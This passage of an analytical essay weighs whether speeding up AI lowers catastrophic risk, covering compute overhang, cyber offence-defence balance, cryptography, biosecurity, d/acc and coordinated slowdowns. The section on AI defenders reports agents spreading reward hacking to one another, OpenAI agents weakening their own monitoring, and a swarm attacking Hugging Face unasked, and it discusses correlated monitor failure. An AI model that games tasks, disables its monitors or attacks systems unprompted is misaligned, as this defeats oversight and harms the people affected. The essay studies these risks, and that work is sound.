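Near-standstill and very fast development are both bad in either column. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion in a revised version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Its abstract says the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive" and possibly high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that this rate may be finite if running more experiments at once makes them disproportionately dangerous. The newsletter still tells executives that risk "is outrun", which is good advice only if they are moving slower than the safest speed.

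### Whether safety work keeps pace

For AI, b depends mainly on whether whatever makes each step safer speeds up along with capabilities. If safety researchers need a certain number of experiments on each generation of models, and better models run those experiments faster, they might be equally well prepared at any speed, which would put b near 1. But if they need a certain number of months, doubling the speed halves their preparation for each new model, and b is higher.

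Some safety work clearly goes faster with more capable models. Researchers can study a dangerous behaviour more easily once a model shows it, and Amodei thinks that safety researchers get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. But as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

That paper shows how much depends on the missing number. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Slowing down without learning anything would only add to the danger, because the step risk would stay the same and the state risk would last longer. But if each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, a year's pause at the start cuts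 the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, the same pause would raise the chance only slightly, from 75 to about 76 per cent.

The paper uses 8.3 per cent because that figure reproduces the AI Futures Project's own estimate of 40 per cent, so it is not evidence that safety research works. The small loss from a failed pause is more informative, although it depends on pausing early. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, so waiting is fairly safe at the start but could be very dangerous near the end with a poorly understood system.

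Institutions are harder to speed up than laboratories. Legislatures have to draft and debate laws, and inspectors need training. Growing wealth can also increase spending on safety, but this effect is slow. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, people become about 65 per cent richer before the hazard starts to fall. Even if AI raised growth to the 10 per cent a year that Jones assumes, people would be only about 16 per cent richer after 18 months. Growth might still protect people well against dangers that last for generations, but it would have little time to affect safety spending during a rapid transition to advanced AI.

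Societies also seem to spend much less on safety than these models recommend. Currie's draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), cites a later paper in which Jones finds that an existential risk of around 1 per cent would justify spending around 2 per cent of GDP to reduce it. In the United States, that would be hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically to reduce existential risk. They think this is probably a great underestimate, partly because it omits the consumption people give up when regulators restrict risky products, but the gap is very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger, people may never take the precautions that growth would have paid for.

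Competition weakens the wealth effect further. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can lead countries to fund dangerous technology however rich they are. Currie tests a milder form of this idea by putting Jones's model into a race between two teams. Growing wealth eventually makes both teams stop racing, because the winner's extra consumption matters less and less to them, but they may stop far too late. In one example with a narrow lead, a single planner would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction, while the racing teams accept about 75 per cent and keep going until consumption has risen about a million-fold. That increase is hard to take literally, but the example shows that wealth alone need not make competitors careful soon enough.

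This suggests that b is probably above 1 for building new frontier systems in a race, where developers gain speed partly by dropping precautions. b could be lower if they gained speed in other ways, such as by getting electricity connections sooner while keeping every test. For dangers that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, b may be close to 0, and technology that reduces them is worth having early. An advocate of the exposure version can therefore make a good case for growth in general. To extend it to frontier AI, she has to show either that safety work keeps pace or that the dangers AI would remove are larger than those it adds.

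### Unused computing power

Another argument for speed is based on the danger of sudden jumps in AI capability. If AI companies hold back while factories keep making chips, unused computing power piles up. When somebody resumes development, AI might improve so quickly that nobody has time to react. On this view, it is better to use the computing power as it arrives, so that people meet each new capability in turn and developers have already made the easy improvements when dangerous systems appear.

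Suppose that speeding AI up by a year now brings the dangerous stage forward by only six months, because progress is slower later on. Society loses a year of preparation now and gets half a year back near the end. If preparation near the end is twice as useful, since researchers then have more relevant systems to study, the two effects cancel out. If it is three times as useful, speeding up now is a net gain. But the six months are a guess, and if a breakthrough today does not slow later progress, society loses the whole year of preparation.

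*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. On these assumptions, a company that resumed at full effort after a year's pause would jump to twice the speed it would have had at each stage without the pause. If b is 2, that reduces the chance of survival in the earlier example from 82 to 67 per cent, before counting anything researchers learned during the pause.

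But the company wouldn't have to resume at full effort. It could follow its old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. So a pause would lead to a jump only if it were badly planned, at least if the company faces no competition. The pile of chips might also be smaller than the argument assumes, because companies buy chips they expect to use, and a long slowdown would reduce their orders.

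Competition makes the problem harder, because a rival might not follow the old schedule. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because its computing power would have kept growing. The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months. Safety research that both sides carry out and verify extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. These figures depend on assumptions about the two countries, but the weakness they illustrate in long pauses is real, and the plan Gan examines includes a five-year pause.

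The argument from unused computing power is also hard to reconcile with the exposure version. A jump is worse than steady progress only if b is above 1. If b were below 1, a jump would be better, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, where skipping a dangerous period removes all the hazard people would have faced during it. An advocate can use both arguments if b is low for the systems of the next year or two and high for the most powerful ones. Her best policy would then be to go quickly now and slowly later, which is close to what Alexander and Bostrom recommend. And if unused chips are the main worry, making fewer chips would reduce it, as would using them sooner.

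## Whether defensive AI outpaces offensive use

Accelerating frontier AI could still be the safer policy if each advance helped defenders more than attackers, as supporters of the defence version expect.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to prevent or absorb an attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats it as many balances, because it depends on who is fighting, how, and for what. AI might help banks more than fraudsters and still make power stations easier to disrupt.

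"Defence outpaces offence" might mean that defence eventually wins, so that attacks rarely succeed, or that it stays ahead throughout, so that attackers never get a period in which they can do catastrophic harm. Winning eventually is enough if people can recover from the harm done in the meantime. A few bad years of credit card fraud might be acceptable if they led to secure software. But if one successful attack in those years could kill millions of people, defence has to stay ahead the whole time. The defence version depends on this stronger claim for the catastrophes it is supposed to prevent, but most of the evidence for that version supports only the weaker claim.

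### Why better tools may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers only half the border, so doubling its length to cover the whole border gives much more than twice the protection. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

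They find a similar pattern in a simple model of software security. Attackers and defenders both search a program for flaws, and a flaw is useful to attackers only if the defenders haven't found it. If the program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders independently find D, the attackers can expect to hold

A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that the defenders don't know about.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them. When each side finds 20, the attackers hold 16 that the defenders missed. If better tools let each side find 40, the attackers hold 24. If each side finds 80, the number falls back to 16, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Whether the next generation of tools makes a program safer therefore depends on how many of its flaws people have already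 found, which nobody knows.

Some kinds of attack may never reach the phase that favours defenders. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80 per cent of the interceptors hit, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, so larger arsenals on both sides probably keep favouring the attacker. With software, though, automation might help defenders sooner than the basic model suggests. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving attackers with fewer that defenders haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-run effect of automation is ambiguous.

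Their model treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it. The results change a good deal if defenders fix only some of the flaws they find before attackers use them:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left to attackers if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 90% | If they fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 40 | 24 | 26 | 32 |
| 80 | 16 | 22 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

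In the last column, the phase that favours defenders never arrives. In this version of the model, it arrives only if defenders are in time to fix more than half of what they find.

A supporter of acceleration can also use the model, because going faster means spending less time in the middle rows. Suppose both sides progress at a steady rate from finding no flaws to finding all of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Doubling the speed then halves the total exposure, which is the number of open flaws summed over time. But if the hurry meant that defenders fixed only half of the flaws they found, total exposure would be the same as at the original speed, and 50 flaws would still be open at the end.

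### Faster fixes, longer exposure

Suppose that once someone announces a flaw, attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit it, and a typical organisation needs 60 days to install the fix. The organisation is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the organisation's to 40, both are faster, but the organisation is now exposed for 39 days.

These figures are invented, and different ones would favour acceleration. If AI made both sides twice as fast, attackers would need 15 days instead of 30 and defenders 30 instead of 60, so the exposed period would fall from 30 days to 15. The defence version of the argument depends on AI speeding up defenders by about as large a factor as attackers.

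There are reasons to doubt that defensive AI will outpace offensive use. An attacker needs only one method that works against one unprotected machine, and usually doesn't mind if the machine crashes. Defenders have to write the fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on all their machines while people are trying to use them. AI can do much of this, but a hospital may still refuse to restart its equipment in the middle of the day, which delays the fix.

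The figures up to 2025 show attackers speeding up. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw, measured from the release of a fix. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, where a negative number means that attackers, on average, exploited flaws before a fix was released. AI can't explain most of this change, because the average was already below zero in 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking. The average also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

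Defenders, meanwhile, got slower. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, described in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, found that the median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to be using, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. But the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to deal with, up from 11. Roughly calculated, 38 per cent of 11 and 26 per cent of 16 are both about four, so organisations seem to have fixed as many as before while the number they faced grew. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied some of the data, compares the defenders' position to a treadmill picking up speed.

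Verizon's data ends in October 2025, before the strongest hacking models existed. More recent reports suggest that the time available to defenders is still shrinking. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* that attackers began using a flaw in a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers within nine hours of the flaw's disclosure. Software developers often keep a flaw confidential until they have a fix. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that this now gives less protection, because AI agents can work out an attack from small public clues (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

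Defenders can't safely install every fix immediately, because a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), found only a limited link to AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Though only one of several outages, it illustrates why careful administrators test fixes before installing them, and this testing takes up some of the 43 days.

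### A head start for defenders

Defenders can gain time if they get the best tools first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published in May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

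Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so a low number was to be expected. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they had time to write fixes. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws had become much easier and that fixing them was now the bottleneck.

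Six months later, the gap had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 open-source flaws in Anthropic's public records, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. Some of the findings were also wrong or unimportant, and maintainers need time to reject those. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

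These numbers understate the project's results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public records cover only open-source software, so they leave out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. Businesses that used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to check their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses not having to wait for volunteers.

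Dependence on volunteers constrains defence. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles reports of flaws in many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October to give its people a rest (Gascón 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency arose, and the foundation still published a record number of flaws in September. But a defence is fragile if it depends on nothing urgent happening while its volunteers rest, and a better AI model doesn't by itself fix that.

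Many organisations are also slow to use existing tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that high investment favours defence is relevant only if defenders invest, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. It focuses on the organisations slowest to adopt AI, which may face attackers with AI before they have any of their own. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that there was only a "limited window" to strengthen defences. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they were particularly worried about hospitals and water treatment plants, which are usually slow to adopt new technology.

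Project Glasswing is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but it fits poorly with the case for general acceleration, because it worked by withholding a model from everyone else. In September, OpenAI similarly said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). In the example with 100 flaws, suppose the defenders' tools can find 40 while the attackers' can still find only 20, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers then hold 12 flaws, compared with 16 when both sides could find 20 and 24 when both could find 40. The defenders' advantage comes from their head start, which lasts only until somebody else releases a similar model, and that may happen soon because Chinese developers are months behind.

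### Cryptography in 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In 2026, AI found weaknesses in several cryptographic methods, and the consequences differed greatly depending on whether anyone was already using the method.

The best outcome was with HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would resist attacks by quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Mythos had found an attack that significantly weakened it. The work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the problem. Its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com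 reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No system in use depended on HAWK, so defenders lost only some work and avoided adopting a weak standard.

Older methods are harder to withdraw. RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and longer keys are harder to break. In September, engineers working with AI agents twice broke the public record for the largest RSA number factored. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large numbers of chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Google DeepMind's AI agents found two further weaknesses in keys of that length, as Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Well-maintained systems stopped using such short keys years ago, but older equipment may still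 depend on them, and some of it can't be updated.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both companies are now moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

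Three days before that statement, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to switch faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

As far as anyone has disclosed, the first people to find these weaknesses wanted to fix them, which favours the premise. But the repair will take years, and for some purposes it will come too late. Someone who copies encrypted messages today can store them until they can be decrypted, and upgrading the system later won't protect those copies. Medical records and diplomatic cables can stay sensitive for decades.

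The day before the companies' statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued against slowing this kind of research, and the companies cited her. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wants researchers to be careful about how they disclose dangerous discoveries. But she thinks that slowing the research itself would not stop adversaries, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which *Fortune* disclosed alongside the article.)

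She is probably right that somebody else would eventually find the same weaknesses. The timing still matters, because if most systems had switched by 2030, a discovery in 2031 would do much less damage than one in 2027. Her argument is most persuasive if adversaries are already close behind. It also supports testing cryptography, which a company could keep doing with its present models even if it stopped building more powerful ones.

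The new methods may have weaknesses too. In late November, Anthropic published results that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the standards the government is switching to. Otto writes that the company reported no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Goldwasser sees little present danger, because the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, raises the more worrying possibility that AI mathematicians might break public-key encryption in general, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. If they did, defence would not win in this field even in the long run, and people would have to find another way to exchange keys. None of the published results comes close to showing that this will happen.

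### Why biology is different

Software may be the most favourable field for defenders, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. Medicines and vaccines have to be tested, manufactured and delivered to one person at a time.

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December, and most of the world's population waited longer. If AI had reduced the design work to an hour, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days sooner, because the rest of the time went into trials, regulatory review and building up production. AI might shorten some of these steps, for instance by choosing better candidates or planning trials more efficiently, but people still have to wait to see whether a vaccine works and is safe.

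A national lead in AI may offer little protection in such a case, because defending can be harder than attacking. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, but their wall example suggests asking whether defenders can cover every route. A vaccine covers one disease or a few closely related ones, and nobody can stockpile vaccines against every disease. Cleaner indoor air and good masks protect against many airborne diseases at once, including ones nobody has identified yet. Early detection also helps against many diseases. If an outbreak doubles every week, finding it three weeks sooner means dealing with an eighth as many cases.

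Attackers also face physical obstacles. Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. These obstacles may protect people better than using defensive AI to counter offensive AI. But a new model could weaken some of them within months of its release, while vaccine factories and ventilation systems take years to build. Accelerating AI therefore helps defenders much less in biology than in software, unless someone also speeds up the physical work.

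### When the defenders are AI systems

As attacks speed up, companies will have to leave more of their defence to AI agents, because people can't read and respond to thousands of events a minute. Plans for preventing loss of control also often rely on AI, with some systems monitoring others. This works only if the monitoring systems don't share the faults of the systems they monitor.

Suppose a company uses three AI monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss only one attack in a thousand. But if half of each monitor's failures come from a flaw they all share, all three miss about one attack in twenty. Adding a fourth monitor with the same flaw would make almost no difference. Similarity helps attackers when the flaw is in the defenders, although it helps defenders when both sides are searching a program for flaws, since the defenders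 find whatever the attackers would have found.

AI agents can also learn from one another to cheat, meaning to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on this with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

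Vaid studied agents doing tasks rather than guarding a system, so these percentages don't measure how often AI defenders would fail. But the results show that agents that behave well in separate tests may not behave well together, so it is risky to assume that a group of monitors will fail independently. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, its agents that weakened their own monitoring in October acted without any such influence.

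Companies can make shared failures less likely by using models from different developers, stopping monitors from seeing each other's verdicts, and adding simple conventional programs that no agent can persuade. These measures don't give complete protection, because developers use similar data and training methods, and a monitor has to read the work of the agent it is checking. Companies can also have an older, weaker model, whose behaviour people understand better, monitor a newer one. But the faster models improve, the further the older model will fall behind the one it monitors.

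### The case that defence wins

Some prominent researchers are confident that defensive AI will outpace offensive use. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told *Time* in February 2024 that if an AI system behaved badly, smarter and better ones would take it down, as police and armies do with people who behave badly. Andreessen expected much the same when he recommended using AI for cyber and biological defence.

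There are good reasons to expect defensive AI to outpace offensive use. Honest people and institutions greatly outnumber attackers and have far more money, so in an open market they should be able to buy more and better AI. They also own the systems they are defending, so they can read, rewrite and test the source code before anyone else sees it. If developers routinely check new programs with the best available tools, most flaws may never reach the public. Anthropic, which sells such tools, expects that important software will eventually be much more secure and hacking much rarer, but that a dangerous period will come first. Outside experts share some of its optimism. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), thinks there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones. He makes an exception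 if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

This makes a strong case that defence eventually wins in software. LeCun's comparison with the police is less convincing for catastrophes. Police forces don't prevent every murder, and societies survive because one murderer can kill only a limited number of people. A police force is also useful only if its officers are on the right side, and developers can't yet verify that about their AI systems with much confidence. A large total budget for defence also doesn't guarantee that the money reaches the volunteer who maintains an essential program or the town that runs a water plant.

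Optimists can reply that delay doesn't solve these problems either. Attackers already have capable models, including ones that anyone can download, and would keep them during a slowdown. If only the most careful companies slowed down, defenders might end up with worse tools than attackers. That serious risk is the best reason to keep improving defenders' tools, but it doesn't justify speeding up everything else at the same time.

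### d/acc and differential development

Buterin made this distinction in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay responding to a manifesto by Andreessen. Many enthusiasts for faster progress call their outlook "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants people to favour kinds that make defence easier than attack and don't require everyone to trust a central authority. His examples include better air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, software mathematically proved free of certain errors, and tools that help people judge whether online claims are true.

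This is a form of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up everything. Bostrom had put forward the same general idea two decades earlier. General acceleration moves attackers and defenders together and leaves it to chance who gains more. Differential development aims directly at the gap between them. The patching example shows how much this matters:

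| Policy | Time attackers need | Time defenders need | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| General acceleration, with equal benefits | 15 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| General acceleration, with attackers gaining more | 1 day | 40 days | 39 days |
| Faster fixing only | 30 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Attackers already fast, then a large effort on fixing | 1 day | 10 days | 9 days |

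The last row is encouraging because once attackers need only a day after an announcement, they can hardly get any faster on that measure, so each day that defenders save reduces exposure by a full day. Fixes do nothing about attacks that start before anyone announces the flaw. Much of what would bring about this outcome has little to do with frontier AI. Governments could pay open-source maintainers, replace equipment that nobody can update, and help hospitals install fixes automatically. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company also intends to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

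The obvious objection to d/acc is that people often can't separate defensive technology from offensive technology. A model that finds a flaw for its owner can also find it for a thief. Even a purely defensive system can encourage aggression, because a country with a perfect missile shield could attack others without fear of retaliation. As with Barnett's example of MRI scanners, the most useful protective technologies may depend on general progress that nobody would have labelled defensive. Someone also has to decide what counts as defence, which gives them power.

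These objections are strongest against attempts to sort whole fields of research into good and bad, and weaker against decisions about who gets a tool first, what gets funded and which safeguards come with a release. The Mythos model was highly dual-use, yet early access still favoured defenders. Air filters, vaccine factories and replacement cryptography have few offensive uses. When it is unclear whether a project helps defenders more, a government can instead fund one that more clearly does.

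Even Buterin, a committed supporter of defensive technology, thinks that defence might need general AI progress to slow down for a while. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he accepted that protective technologies might not be ready if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, giving the world a way to cut the computing power of large data centres by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

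Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that it is very useful to establish whether the balance currently favours attackers or defenders, because the aim either way is to push it further towards defence. That is good advice for policymakers, but it doesn't make the defence version of the two-scenario argument sound. An advocate of general acceleration still has to show that faster AI development would itself push the balance towards defence soon enough. A government could describe either subsidising bigger data centres or paying people to fix old software as investing in defence, but only with the software repairs could it be reasonably sure that it wasn't helping attackers more than defenders.

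## Choices between racing and stopping

The argument compares only two options, accelerating and holding back. Advocates usually take holding back to mean that one country or company stops permanently while everyone else continues. That is the least attractive way to slow down, so showing that racing is better than it doesn't show that racing is the best policy.

In the earlier case, a reckless rival gains the lead if America holds back. Accelerating scored 10 if AI is harmless and −2 if it is dangerous, while holding back scored 8 and −32.8, so accelerating dominated. A third option is for the leading developers to slow down together. If this delays the benefits as much as America holding back alone, but the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous case is only 10 per cent, the joint slowdown scores 8 and 1.2. Accelerating is then better by 2 if AI is harmless but worse by 3.2 if it is dangerous,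 so it no longer dominates. On these invented figures, the joint slowdown is the better choice if the chance that AI is dangerous is above about 38 per cent.

An advocate can answer that no such slowdown is a realistic option. She may be right, but she then has to argue about what developers and governments can achieve, as well as about the two scenarios.

### The range of choices

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) counts three things as slowing down: reducing the general pace of progress, moving people and money from the riskiest work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. Most of the methods she lists are undramatic. For example, funders can support other work, laboratories can publish less of what helps their competitors, and governments can restrict the supply of chips.

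| Choice | What a developer or country does | Must rivals join? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | Agrees with rivals on a slower common pace | Yes | Trust, verification and antitrust law |
| Slowing the most dangerous work | Holds back some research, such as using AI to improve AI, and continues the rest | No, but it works better if they do | Deciding which work is dangerous |
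| Limits triggered by tests | Continues until a model shows a specified ability or fault, then stops | No, but it works better if they do | The test may miss the danger |
| Keeping pace | Stays level with a rival, or just ahead, without trying to extend the lead | No | Judging where the rival is |
| Shared safety work | Moves effort from capabilities to safety research that rivals can use | No | Rivals may ignore it |

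Slowing only the most dangerous work is a form of differential development. Grace uses the Asilomar conference as a model for limits triggered by tests. After a moratorium, the first researchers to recombine DNA set guidelines there that prohibited certain experiments. Such limits are only as reliable as the tests that trigger them, and METR's reviewers had doubts about Anthropic's tests.

Keeping pace is close to Lifland's fallback, in which the United States would go as slowly as it could without losing. People who favor this policy accept the main premise of the race version, that falling behind is dangerous, but reject the usual conclusion that the country should accelerate.

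Shared safety work can make sense even against a rival who devotes everything to speed. In one of Grace's models of this situation, AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player who does no safety work has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If she devotes everything to safety, she has no chance of finishing first, but half of her safety work also protects the rival's system. This is her best choice, because she values a rival's victory with some safety more than an even chance of winning with none. Grace says these models probably aren't very good. The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the safety work carries over to the rival. That share would be much lower if the rival ignored the player's research or built a very different kind of system.

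### Whether people can slow a technology down

Grace replies to the objection that valuable technologies are unstoppable by listing some that people have slowed because of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of food. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning or the genetic manipulation of humans, although they have no explicit agreement to avoid them. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

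These examples show that restraint is possible, but most are easier cases than AI. Cloning, for example, gives no country a military advantage within a few years. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the two superpowers built tens of thousands of them before agreeing to limits.

Grace also argues that people can coordinate without a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because nobody benefits from it. If people came to believe that building a certain AI system would probably kill them, they would need no further incentive not to build it.

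In Grace's game, two players each decide whether to build, and the best choice depends on the size of the danger. Building costs 1. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, a disaster may occur in which both players lose 10. Grace works through the case where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A player who builds alone scores −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 that each gets if neither builds. But if the other player builds, joining in scores −6 on average and abstaining scores −10. At those odds, each player should do whatever the other does.

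With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and copy the other player in between. The typical machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. That is low enough to favour racing under these payoffs, which make extinction no worse than losing to the other player. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower limit falls to about 8 per cent, and many of those researchers would want to build only if the other side did.

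Grace is tentative about her conclusions. She thinks the first guess about whether to try to slow some AI research should be "probably", and she mainly objects that people had dismissed the idea without examining it.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading developer, asked companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

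His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check whether it was following its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

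Rivals quickly endorsed the general idea. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needs to slow down. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, replied that Amodei was "right", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). But endorsing a slowdown that needs everyone's agreement commits a company to very little, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

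Amodei's plan also keeps much of the race version. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thinks that if those projects pulled ahead, they would take risks that American companies avoid, and might dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. He therefore wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking cooperation on safety.

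This condition is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hopes for the slowdown. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Most recent estimates put the American lead at less than that, so America would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

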